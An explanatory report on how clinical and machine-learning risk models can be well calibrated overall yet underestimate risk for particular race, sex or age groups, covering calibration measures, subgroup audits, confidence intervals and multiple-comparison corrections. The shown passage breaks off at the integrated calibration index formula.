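# Calibration Error Across Race, Sex and Age: How Risk Models That Are Right on Average Underestimate Particular Groups

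## What does it mean for a risk model to be calibrated?

A risk model is a formula or computer program that takes facts about a person, such as age, blood pressure or a laboratory result, and returns the probability that a particular event will happen to them. The event might be a heart attack within ten years, a tumour turning out to be malignant, or a new arrest. Statisticians call this probability the predicted risk, or score. A model is calibrated when its predicted risks match how often the event happens. If a calibrated model gives a large number of people a risk of 10%, about one in ten of them should have the event.

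A model can pass that test over a whole population and still underestimate risk for people of one race, sex or age range. Whether it counts as calibrated depends on the test, and some tests are far easier to pass than others.

### A statin prescription and its threshold

Statins lower cholesterol, which reduces the risk of heart attack and stroke. Since March 2026, doctors following the main US guideline estimate that risk with the PREVENT-ASCVD equations, which give the chance of a fatal or non-fatal heart attack or stroke within ten years. Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, explain how the estimate should guide treatment. Below 3%, the doctor mostly talks about diet and exercise. From 3% to just under 5%, doctor and patient discuss whether a statin makes sense. From 5%, the doctor should recommend a statin, and from 10%, a high-intensity statin.

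A cut-off like this is a decision threshold, the predicted risk at which the advice changes. Choosing one means weighing the harm of treating somebody who would have stayed well against the harm of not treating somebody who would have become ill. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) that treating everyone above a threshold t means accepting up to (1 − t)/t unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. That is up to nine at a threshold of 10% and nineteen at 5%.

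That reasoning only works if 5% of people with a predicted risk of 5% go on to have an event. The American Heart Association's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2026), a pocket version of the statin guideline, puts the point where benefit exceeds harm at an event rate of about 3% in ten years. This figure is based on events counted in randomised trials, not on predicted scores. The pocket guide also shows how much the scale of the scores can affect who is considered for statins. PREVENT estimates are about 40–50% lower than those of the Pooled Cohort Equations, the older model they replaced, so considering statins from 3% on the new equations includes about as many US adults as considering them from 5% on the old ones.

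Suppose a doctor enters a patient's details into a risk model and gets a 4% chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Nobody can check that figure against the patient alone, who will either have one or not. The only check is to gather many people, count the events and compare the count with the predictions. The levels of calibration differ in which people are grouped for this comparison. In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models*, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) named four levels (mean, weak, moderate and strong), and medical statisticians still use these names.

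### The right number of events in total

Mean calibration gathers everybody. The sum of all the predicted risks in a population is the number of events to expect; ten people at 4% and ten at 6% make one expected event. The observed-to-expected ratio compares that sum with the count:

O:E = number of events observed ÷ sum of predicted risks

An O:E ratio above 1 means more events happened than the model predicted. In their 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers built it on 5,909 patients from 1999 to 2012. In a later set of 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour and the O:E ratio was 1.23, so the predicted risks added up to only about 353.

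In this report, calibration error is the observed event rate minus the average predicted risk, so a positive value means that the model underestimates risk. For ADNEX, the observed rate was 48.5% and the average prediction was about 39.5%, a calibration error of +9 percentage points. Some machine-learning papers instead subtract the observed rate from the predicted risk, so their figures appear below with the sign reversed.

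### The intercept and the slope

Nine points mean one thing at a risk of 50% and quite another at 4%, so statisticians also measure the gap in odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. The calibration intercept is the number a that makes this equation fit the observed outcomes best:

logit(actual risk) = a + logit(predicted risk)

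A well-calibrated model has an intercept of 0, and a positive intercept means that the model underestimates risk. ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81, so the women's odds of cancer were on average about 2.25 times (e to the power 0.81) the odds that ADNEX predicted. If the shift were the same for every woman, a woman with a predicted risk of 5% would have an actual risk of between 10% and 11%, which is above the 10% threshold that experts often recommend for choosing the more extensive operation.

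The calibration slope is the number b in a version of the equation that lets the spread of the predictions vary too:

logit(actual risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk)

The target for the slope, b, is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, too high for people at high risk and too low for people at low risk. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a model for coronary artery disease that had a slope of 0.63 when doctors in Innsbruck tested it on 4,888 patients. If the intercept, a, is 0, a slope of 0.63 means that a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to an actual risk of 80%, and a predicted risk of 10% to an actual risk of 20%. A model is calibrated in the weak sense when its intercept is 0 and its slope is 1.

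The name "calibration slope" is misleading because the slope can't measure calibration without the intercept. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93 (confidence interval 0.83 to 1.05), so the spread of its predictions was about right, but the predictions were too low nearly everywhere. *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration* (Stevens and Poppe, 2018) reviewed 40 papers that used the slope and found that 30 presented it as a measure of calibration.

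### The right rate at each predicted value

Moderate calibration gathers everybody who received the same predicted risk. With Y = 1 for an event and p for the predicted risk, it requires that

P(Y = 1 | p = r) = r, for every value r

If a risk model is calibrated, 4 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 4% should have a heart attack or stroke, as should 12 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 12%. *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* (2026) uses the term auto-calibration for this property.

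Analysts usually check calibration with a reliability diagram, also known as a calibration plot. Few people share exactly the same predicted risk, so the analyst sorts people into bins of similar predictions and plots each bin's observed event rate against its average prediction. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal, and points above it mean the model underestimates risk. The idea comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a 1920 table that sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten bins. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%.

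A calibration plot depends on how the predictions are binned. Two wide bins hide most of the pattern, while many narrow ones leave too few cases in each to estimate a rate. A smooth curve drawn through the individual outcomes avoids binning, but it also needs enough data. The 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues cites a suggested minimum of 200 people with the event and 200 without.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number. Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014), in *Binary Classifier Calibration*, defined it over ten bins:

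ECE = sum over bins of (share of people in the bin) × |observed rate − average prediction|

Silva Filho and colleagues give a worked example with 30 cases in five bins. The last column here keeps the sign that ECE drops.

| Range of predicted risk | Cases | Average prediction | Observed rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.18 | +0.08 |
| above 0.2 to 0.4 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.43 | +0.08 |
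| above 0.4 to 0.6 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.24 |
| above 0.6 to 0.8 | 7 | 0.77 | 0.29 | −0.48 |
| above 0.8 to 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | +0.05 |

Weighting the gaps by the number of cases and ignoring their signs gives an ECE of 0.187. Keeping the signs gives −0.085, because underestimates in three of the bins offset part of the overestimates in the other two. Absolute values prevent errors from cancelling between bins but hide their direction, so a model with an ECE of 0.187 could give estimates that are mostly too high or mostly too low. Errors can also still cancel within a bin.

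ECE also depends on an arbitrary choice of bins. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) points out that some correction methods adjust a model within a set of bins and then report the error over the same bins, which is circular. The machine-learning literature also uses a variant of ECE for models that choose among many possible answers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) compares the probability such a model gives to its top answer with how often that answer is correct. Both versions sort cases by predicted value, whereas variable-based calibration error (VECE) sorts them by another variable, such as age.

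### The right rate for each group and each kind of person

A risk model is calibrated within a group, such as people of one race, sex or age range, if its predictions match the event rate in that group. This can mean predicting the right total number of events in each group or, more strictly, the right event rate at each predicted value in each group. Moderate calibration does not guarantee it. Suppose 500 men and 500 women all have a predicted risk of 4%, and 30 of the men and 10 of the women have a heart attack or stroke. The overall rate is 4%, as predicted, but the men's rate is 6%, which is above the threshold for recommending a statin.

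Strong calibration requires the predicted risk to match the actual rate for every combination of the facts the model uses, such as 58-year-old women who smoke and have a particular blood pressure and cholesterol level. No data set can confirm it, because twenty yes-or-no facts alone make more than a million combinations, most of them with nobody in them. In 2019 Van Calster and colleagues called strong calibration utopic and advised against aiming for it. *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks* (2023) reports that the 2016 hierarchy came with the argument that moderate calibration should be the final standard for risk models.

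That argument is convincing for a million combinations but much weaker for six or eight large groups, where anyone can count the events. *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2023) keeps strong calibration as the ideal and treats the practical problem as testing whether any badly calibrated subgroup exists. The medical statisticians have also moved some way toward checking subgroups. The 2024 guidance suggests separate calibration plots for subgroups as a step beyond moderate calibration, and does this for ADNEX by menopausal status.

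Papers use these names differently. Feng and colleagues use "moderate" for calibration in a few groups chosen in advance, not for the right rate at each predicted value. For models with more than two possible outcomes, *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (Barbera, Perini and colleagues, 2025) uses "strong" to mean that the whole list of predicted probabilities matches the observed frequencies. With only two outcomes, this is the same as moderate calibration in the sense of the right rate at each predicted value.

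No real model meets any of these levels exactly, so someone has to choose a tolerance. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) accepts a model as calibrated in the mean if its average prediction is within 0.01 of the true rate, and in the weak sense if the intercept and slope are also within 0.1 of their targets. For the moderate level, it adds a limit of 0.015 on the integrated calibration index (ICI), a smoothed relative of ECE. When only 3% of people have the event, it multiplies the limits on the probability scale by 0.3. Tighter limits seem right for rare events, because an error of one percentage point can determine whether someone is prescribed a statin but hardly matters for an ovarian tumour with a 49% chance of malignancy.

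### Discrimination

Calibration is easy to confuse with discrimination, which is how well a model ranks people by risk. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who has the event received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen person who does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

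AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, not their size. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91. As the 2024 guidance notes, dividing all its predicted risks by 100 would not change that figure, although no woman's predicted risk would then come near the 10% threshold. Conversely, a model that gives everybody the base rate (the share of the whole population in which the event happens) has an ECE of 0 but cannot rank people by risk.

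A comparison of two British heart-disease models shows how calibration can affect treatment. In data on 2 million patients, NICE Framingham ranked patients very slightly better than QRISK2-2011, with an AUC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. At the 20% threshold then in use, Framingham would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and QRISK2 would have selected 110. Underestimating risk instead leaves people untreated. Many researchers nonetheless report only how well a model ranks patients. *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease* (2026) reviewed 69 studies and found any measure of calibration in only 31.

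### What "local calibration" can mean

Researchers often use "local calibration" for something finer than an average over everybody, but they define it in different ways. In *Local calibration* (Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2022), it means calibration among similar cases. For each case, their measure finds others in the same bin (a group with similar predicted values) that are also close in feature space, the list of numbers by which a neural network represents each input. It then averages the error over them, giving the closest cases the most weight. A setting called the bandwidth controls how far the neighbourhood reaches, from single cases when it is very small to the whole bin when it is very large. On a standard collection of photographs, the bin with the best overall calibration had an average error of 0.0061 but an average local error of 0.0411, nearly seven times as much, because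 predictions that were too high in some regions of the feature space cancelled out predictions that were too low in others.

*Local Matters* (2026) extends local calibration to forecasts that give a range instead of a probability, and tests whether the range contains the right share of outcomes near a given point. Research on heart-disease guidelines has used the term differently, to mean the error at a decision threshold, where a wrong estimate can change the advice.

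Here, local calibration means calibration within a group or at a particular age, and local calibration bias is the calibration error there. Applying these definitions requires knowing each person's group and age, but doesn't require a feature space or a threshold.

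## How can a model be right on average and wrong for a group?

A population's calibration error is the average of its groups' errors, weighted by group size. A model can therefore have an overall error of zero and still underestimate risk for one group if it overestimates risk for others.

### The weighted average

To get the overall calibration error, take each person's outcome (1 for an event, 0 for none), subtract the predicted risk, add up the differences and divide by the number of people. Sorting people into groups first does not change the sum, so as long as each person belongs to one group only,

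overall error = sum over groups of (group's share of the population) × (group's calibration error)

Suppose a model gives 10,000 people a risk of 10% each, and 1,000 of them have the event, so the average prediction is exactly right. But 8,000 of these people belong to group A and 2,000 to group B, and the event is more common in one group than in the other.

| Group | People | Expected events | Observed events | Observed rate | Calibration error | Share × error |
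|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 800 | 700 | 8.75% | −1.25 points | −1 point |
| B | 2,000 | 200 | 300 | 15% | +5 points | +1 point |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 0 | 0 |

The model predicts 100 too few events in group B and 100 too many in group A. These errors cancel, so the ratio of observed to expected events (O:E) is 1 overall, but it is 1.5 in group B.

Average calibration also depends on each group's share of the population. If another hospital used the same model on equal numbers of people from A and B, and the event rate in each group stayed the same, the overall rate would be about 11.9% and the model would underestimate it by 1.9 points. Its predictions would still be no better or worse for any member of either group.

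*Same Hospital, Different Outcome* (Ryder, Badarny and colleagues, 2026) examined how a single model of in-hospital death performed for Jewish and Arab stroke patients at one hospital in northern Israel. The model predicted 41 deaths, and 41 patients died. However, it predicted 25.4 deaths among Jewish patients, of whom 31 died, and 15.6 among Arab patients, of whom 10 died. Fitting an ordinary logistic regression forces the predicted and actual totals to match in the data it is fitted to, so a perfect total is little evidence that a model is accurate. The difference between the groups is also weak evidence, because with so few deaths it could be chance, and the confidence intervals for both groups include zero error.

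### The same cancellation at each predicted value

The model in the example also passes the stricter test of moderate calibration. Everyone has a predicted risk of 10%, and 10% of them have the event, so the ECE is 0.

No useful model gives everybody the same risk, but the 10,000 people could just as well be those who received a 10% prediction from a model that gives many different ones. The weighted average works for them alone:

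error at predicted value r = sum over groups of (group's share of the people with prediction r) × (group's error at r)

A group's share here means its share of the people with a given prediction, which can differ from one prediction to the next. A group that makes up 20% of the population might make up half of the people with a predicted risk of 30%.

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give the example of a calibrated cancer model that assigns some people a risk of 60%. Because the model is calibrated, 60% of these people have cancer. But they could consist of two equally large subgroups, one in which everybody has cancer and another in which only 20% do.

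A model can also be right on average across the whole range of predictions and still be wrong for particular groups. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, generated 10,000 artificial cases in three clusters. The true log-odds equalled the predicted log-odds in one cluster, were higher by 1 in another, and were lower by 1 in the third. Where the model predicted 50%, the true probabilities were therefore 50%, 73% and 27%, which average to 50% if the clusters are equally common there. The reliability diagram for all the cases together looked close to perfect, but the diagrams for the separate clusters showed large errors.

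Fitting a model to pooled data pushes the average error at each predicted value towards zero, so if the model still underestimates risk for one group, it tends to overestimate risk for another.

### Groups within groups

Risk also varies by age within Group B. Of its 2,000 members, 1,000 are under 60, and 50 of them (5%) have the event. The other 1,000 are over 60, and 250 of them (25%) have it. The model predicts 10% for everyone, so it overestimates risk by 5 percentage points for the younger half and underestimates it by 15 for the older half.

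Now suppose the developers notice that the model underestimates risk in group B and raise the prediction for all its members to 15%. That is the correct average for B, but it is 10 points too high for the younger half and 10 points too low for the older half. If doctors treat people whose predicted risk is at least 20%, the older half still go untreated, even though their actual risk is 25%.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, point out that a lender could discriminate by giving every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average probability of repaying a loan. The predictions would be perfectly calibrated for the community, but the members who were well able to repay would lose out.

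Checking race, sex and age one at a time can also miss errors. Suppose a model underestimates risk by 5 points for young men and old women and overestimates it by 5 points for old men and young women, and the four groups are equally large. The average error is then zero for men, women, the young and the old. Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, therefore looked at combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. They tested two widely used medical models, the Pooled Cohort Equations for heart disease and stroke and the FRAX tool for bone fractures, each on more than a million patients. Both were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in a substantial portion of the subpopulations.

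We can measure the cancellation by averaging the sizes of the group errors, ignoring their signs. In the running example, this average is 0 for the whole population, 2 points for groups A and B, and 3 points once B is split by age. Splitting can never lower it, because the absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values. Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023) prove this for ECE in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*. Breaking down the errors at each predicted value by a second variable gives a result at least as large as the ECE, and larger whenever errors of opposite sign have cancelled. Their second variable is how closely a case resembles others in the data. In their example, a model reports 70% confidence in every case but is right 50% of the time in one half of the cases and 90% in the other. The ECE is 0, while the average error across the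 two halves is 20 points.

That theorem is about true rates. In a finite data set, splitting also adds chance variation, even if the model is perfect. If every person counted as a separate group, a perfect model's prediction of 10% would miss by 10 points for people without the event and by 90 points for people with it, an average of 18 points. A larger calibration error after a finer split is therefore not enough to show that the model is wrong.

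Grouping patients by health can also reveal offsetting errors. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, studied a commercial score that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. Using public synthetic data modelled on real patient records, they converted the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The average prediction was 1.35 conditions, and patients had an average of 1.36. But in a group of patients with many earlier conditions, who made up about a third of the records, the average prediction was 0.78 conditions too low. In four healthier groups it was between 0.19 and 0.72 too high. An average overestimate of about 0.4 in two thirds of the records offsets an underestimate of 0.78 in the remaining third. Modenesi and colleagues note that errors could still cancel within each group.

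### Why a small group can carry a large error unnoticed

With only two groups and an overall error of zero, the weighted average gives

error in B = −(share of A ÷ share of B) × error in A

Group A is four times the size of group B, so an error of 1.25 points in A offsets an opposite error of 5 points in B. If B made up 2% of the population instead of 20%, A would be 49 times its size. An overestimate of 0.1 points for A, which few people would think worth correcting, would offset an underestimate of 4.9 points for B.

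A small group's error can also go unnoticed when no other error offsets it. Suppose a model predicts 20 events in a group of 200 people and 30 occur, while it predicts the right number of events among the other 9,800. The total is 1,010 events instead of 1,000, an overall error of 0.1 points. Chance alone typically moves a total of this size by about 30 events, so the extra ten would not stand out. Within the group of 200, chance typically moves the count by about four, so ten extra events would be a reason to look further, but not proof of an error.

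A test of a model's overall error can miss errors that offset each other. Modenesi and colleagues added errors of opposite sign to different regions of simulated data, so that the overall error was close to zero. A statistical test of the overall error detected a problem in at most 0.7% of the runs.

Summarizing error across many groups requires choosing how much a small group should count. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) proposes weighting each group's error in inverse proportion to the standard deviation that error would have if the model were perfectly calibrated. A group's weight then grows roughly with the square root of its size, so group A would count about twice as much as group B, rather than four times as much. A group of 200 in a population of 10,000 would still have only about a seventh of the weight of the other 9,800 people taken as one group.

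### When ECE is zero and the error by group is large

How large can the cancelled errors be? Kelly and Smyth (2022), in *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, answered this for models that choose among K classes, or possible answers. They used the variant of ECE that compares accuracy with confidence, the probability that a model gives to the answer it picks. Their VECE measures the same kind of gap at each value of another variable. Kelly and Smyth proved that a model can have an ECE of 0 and a VECE of

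0.5 − 1/(2K)

For two classes this is 0.25, or 25 percentage points. Suppose a model always reports 75% confidence. It is always right for people under 50, who make up half the population, and right 50% of the time for everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 75%, which matches its confidence, so its ECE is 0. But it is 25 points underconfident for the younger half and 25 points overconfident for the older half, so its VECE for age is 25 points.

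The 75% is the midpoint between a random guess (50% with two classes) and certainty. With ten classes, a guess is right 10% of the time, the midpoint is 55%, and the VECE is 45 points. As the number of classes grows, the VECE approaches 50 points.

The gap between ECE and VECE can be larger than in the theorem, which assumes that the model does at least as well as guessing in both halves of the population. Suppose a two-class model predicts the event for everyone with confidence just above 50%, and everybody in one half has the event while nobody in the other half does. The model is then always right in one half and always wrong in the other, so its ECE is almost 0 and its VECE is almost 50 points.

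Kelly and Smyth also proved the reverse, that VECE can be 0 while ECE is 0.5 − 1/(2K). Suppose a two-class model (K = 2) reports 50% confidence for half the people of every age and 100% for the rest, but is right 75% of the time in both halves. Average confidence and accuracy are then both 75% at every age, so the VECE is 0, but every prediction's confidence is off by 25 points, so the ECE is 0.25.

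The two measures must agree when the model is overconfident at every confidence level and every age, or underconfident at all of them. No errors cancel in either case, so both measures equal the gap between overall accuracy and average confidence. Kelly and Smyth found this kind of overconfidence in a neural network that used 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Its ECE and its VECE for age were both 20.67%. After they adjusted its confidence with a standard method that ignores age, the ECE fell to 1.65%, but the VECE fell only to 9.59%, because the model was now overconfident at some ages and underconfident at others.

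### What "overconfident" means

In this kind of research, a model is overconfident when it assigns too high a probability to the label it considers more likely. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) defines overconfidence for two outcomes in this way. When the predicted risk is below 50%, the more likely label is "no event", so an overconfident model underestimates the risk, whereas above 50% it overestimates it.

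| Predicted risk | More likely label | "Overconfident" means | "Underconfident" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | No event | Risk underestimated | Risk overestimated |
| Above 50% | Event | Risk overestimated | Risk underestimated |

In the running example, a predicted risk of 10% is the same as 90% confidence that nothing will happen. For group B that is right only 85% of the time, so the model is 5 points overconfident, which means it underestimates risk by 5 points. Xiong and colleagues describe a hypothetical patient with dark skin who has a 40% risk of skin cancer, while the model is 98% confident that there is none. The model is therefore predicting a risk of only 2%, which could delay treatment.

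Other researchers use the words differently. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call a model underconfident wherever its score is lower than the observed rate.

The two kinds of error can also differ in size when a group includes predictions on both sides of 50%. Suppose half of a group has a predicted risk of 30% and an actual risk of 40%, and the other half has a predicted risk of 70% and an actual risk of 80%. The model underestimates risk by 10 percentage points in both halves. Its confidence is 70% for every member, and its labels are right for 60% of the first half and 80% of the second, or 70% overall. A VECE based on confidence would therefore be zero for this group. To find out whether a model underestimates a group's risk, an analyst has to compare the predicted risk with the event rate.

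## How is the error measured group by group?

Measuring calibration error by group requires each person's predicted risk, actual outcome and group. The arithmetic takes minutes, but it is harder to work out how much of a group's apparent error is due to chance. Some popular summaries of calibration error also overstate the error for small groups.

### Naming the groups first

Statisticians call a calibration error computed separately in each group a stratified estimate. The auditor should choose the groups before seeing any results, because even a perfectly calibrated model will look miscalibrated in some groups by chance. An auditor who then tests only those groups will report chance errors as real ones. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), whose paper *meval* presents a software toolbox for auditing medical-imaging models, call this HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known".

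Researchers usually start by measuring calibration error by race, sex and age. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) describes how two heart-disease models performed by age in 1.1 million women. Across all the women, the ratio of observed to expected events (O:E) was 0.97 for the Framingham score and 0.99 for QRISK2, so both looked well calibrated. In five-year age bands, Framingham overestimated risk from ages 40 to 64 and underestimated it from 70 to 74, while QRISK2 was accurate throughout.

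The audit must also include only people whose data were not used to develop the model. If sex is an input to an ordinary logistic regression, the predicted and observed totals match for men and women separately in the development data. An audit by sex on those data would find an error of exactly zero, even if the model's predictions were wrong for men or women at the next hospital.

### The figures for each group

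In the example of 10,000 people who all have a predicted risk of 10%, the auditor adds up the predicted risks in each group to get the expected number of events, then counts the events that occurred. Those counts give the calibration error (observed rate minus average prediction), the O:E ratio and the calibration intercept. Each figure needs a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would include the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples.

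| Group | People | Expected events | Observed events | Calibration error in points | O:E ratio | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 800 | 700 | −1.25 (−1.9 to −0.6) | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.94) | −0.15 (−0.22 to −0.07) |
| B | 2,000 | 200 | 300 | +5 (+3.4 to +6.6) | 1.50 (1.34 to 1.66) | +0.46 (+0.34 to +0.59) |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 (−0.6 to +0.6) | 1.00 (0.94 to 1.06) | 0 (−0.07 to +0.07) |

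The interval for the calibration error is approximately

error ± 1.96 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) ÷ number of people)

The square root is the standard error, the typical size of chance variation in the observed rate. For group B it is √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 2,000), or 0.8 points, so the interval extends about 1.6 points either way. Chance is not a plausible explanation for an error of 5 points. Judging by the intercept, the actual odds of the event in group B are between 1.4 and 1.8 times the predicted odds.

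When predictions vary within a group, this formula gives a slightly wider interval than necessary, because the model has already predicted part of the variation in outcomes. Many analysts use the bootstrap instead. They draw a random sample of the same size from the group, with replacement, and recalculate the error. They do this perhaps 1,000 times, and the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Van Calster and colleagues used the bootstrap for every measure they reported on ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, in their 2024 guidance.

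The table has no calibration slope, because a slope describes how outcomes change as predictions change and everyone here has the same prediction. In a real group, where predictions vary, the auditor would also fit the slope and draw a calibration curve using only that group's members. This is because errors at low and high predicted risks can cancel within a group, just as they do between groups. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, recommend reporting the O:E ratio, intercept, slope and a smoothed curve with intervals, ideally for key subgroups too. They tested a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients. Its O:E ratio was 1.01, but its slope was 0.72. The predictions were accurate up to about 15% and too high above 20%. Riley and colleagues add that this may do little harm, because a doctor is unlikely to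 treat a patient at very high risk differently from one at high risk.

Many papers report a Hosmer–Lemeshow test instead, which sorts people into bins of predicted risk and returns a single p-value. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) and Riley and colleagues (2024) advised against it. The bins are arbitrary, and the p-value doesn't give the size of the error or its direction, which is what an audit by group needs most. The p-value also depends on sample size, so a large group with a trivial error can fail the test while a small group with a serious error passes.

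Modenesi and colleagues estimate both the error in each group and the gap between groups, because a group's risk can be underestimated whether or not its error differs from another group's. The gap between B and A is 5 − (−1.25) = 6.25 points, with an interval of about ±1.7. If a model underestimated everyone's risk by 5 points, the gap would be zero, but every group could still get too little treatment.

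### What 100 people can reveal

Suppose group B had only 100 members and 15 of them had the event. The observed rate would still be 15% and the calibration error +5 points, but the interval would now be about ±7 points, from −2 to +12. The data would be consistent with either a model that slightly overestimates the group's risk or one that predicts less than half of it.

Such a result is sometimes mistakenly read as "no significant error". *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) makes this argument about the share of events that a model misses. It reports wide, overlapping intervals for groups defined by race, age and gender, and concludes that the samples were too small to settle whether the model worked equally well for everyone. To claim that a group is well calibrated, an auditor should set a tolerance, perhaps one percentage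 point, and check that the whole interval lies inside it.

Measuring a group's calibration error precisely requires many people. The confidence interval narrows with the square root of the group's size, so halving its width requires four times as many people. At an event rate of 15%, a 95% interval of ±2 percentage points requires about 1,200 people, and one of ±1 point requires about 4,900.

The formula fails when there are very few events. If 2 people in 100 have the event, it gives a rate of 2% ± 2.7 points, a range that includes negative rates. The Wilson interval, which Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox uses for proportions, gives 0.6% to 7.0%.

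Estimating a calibration curve takes more data than estimating a single rate. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 studies of a covid-19 model, each with 100 patients, and generated the outcomes so that the model was perfectly calibrated. The curves still varied widely. Where the model predicted a risk of 0 to 5%, the observed risk on the curves ranged from about 0 to 30%, and where it predicted 90%, the observed risk ranged from about 60% to 100%.

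By their calculation, estimating this model's slope with reasonable precision takes 949 patients, 408 of them with the event. At that size, most of the curves stayed within a band 5 to 15 points wide. The O:E ratio needs only 423 patients. Neither total allows for subgroups. An audit of eight groups, each with a similar mix of risks, would need about 7,600 patients to estimate every group's slope that precisely. For small data sets, Van Calster and colleagues consider it defensible to report only the intercept and slope, without the curve. With 100 people and 15 events, the data set is probably too small to estimate even the slope, and it supports little more than the signed error with its interval.

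### Race by sex by age

Errors can cancel within a group, so auditors have good reason to look at combinations such as older women of one race. But each split shrinks the samples. Dividing the 2,000 people in group B by sex and ten age bands gives 20 cells averaging 100 people. If the error is 5 points in every cell, each confidence interval still extends about 7 points either way, so most cells will be inconclusive even though the error for B as a whole is clear.

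Estimates for some groups are often very uncertain in real data sets. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) tested models that diagnose heart disease from ultrasound images, using balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on each diagnosis. The confidence interval was 21.1 points wide for white patients and between 66.6 and 100 points wide for other groups. An interval 100 points wide contains every possible value, so the study could draw no conclusion about accuracy for those patients.

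One response is to pool information across groups. *Model-based metrics* (2021) proposes fitting a second, statistical model to everyone in the audit to describe how the risk model's performance varies with characteristics such as sex and age. The estimate for older women then also uses outcomes from older men and younger women. A similar regression method in *A structured regression approach* narrowed the intervals by up to 20%, about the same gain as auditing 50% more people.

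The gain from sharing information across groups depends on assumptions about how the groups resemble one another. If a risk model's underestimates for young men and old women offset its overestimates for old men and young women, an evaluation model with one effect for sex and one for age would estimate zero error in all four groups. Detecting the errors would require an extra term for the combination of sex and age, which brings back much of the uncertainty that sharing information was meant to remove.

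Sutariya and Petersen take a simpler approach, letting the user set a minimum size below which the toolbox ignores a group. This is sensible for testing, but it can remove the least-studied patients from the report. Listing a small group's size and stating that there are too few data is better than omitting the group.

### More comparisons, more false alarms

A 95% interval misses the true value about one time in twenty. An auditor who checks 20 perfectly calibrated, non-overlapping groups one by one will therefore get one false alarm on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models for 16 diseases, computed ECE in 1,248 group-level cells. Testing that many cells at the usual 5% level would produce about 62 false alarms even if the models were perfectly calibrated in every cell.

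The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with 20 groups, each is tested at 0.25%. Sutariya and Petersen use the Holm–Bonferroni version, which is less strict. It ranks the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 20, the next with 0.05 ÷ 19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *KAISEN* applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to its comparisons, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. This allows a few false alarms but finds more real differences.

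All of these corrections make real errors harder to detect. For a group of 100 with a 15% event rate, a Bonferroni correction for 20 groups widens the interval from ±7 to about ±11 percentage points. This is a serious problem when a missed error leaves patients untreated. It seems reasonable to apply little or no correction to a few groups named in advance and a strict one to anything found by searching the data.

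Running fewer tests also helps. Comparing 20 groups in pairs takes 190 tests, but comparing each with a single reference takes 20. Sutariya and Petersen compare each group with people who differ from it on every characteristic, so women under 25 are compared with men of 25 and over. This leaves out young men and older women, so the choice of reference affects what is being compared as well as the number of tests.

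### The integrated calibration index

A calibration curve for each of 20 groups is a lot to read, so researchers often reduce each curve to a number. The integrated calibration index, or ICI, is the average distance between the smoothed curve and the diagonal line of perfect calibration. If c(pᵢ) is the height of the curve at person i's predicted risk pᵢ, then over n people

ICI = (1/n) × sum over people of |c(pᵢ) − pᵢ|

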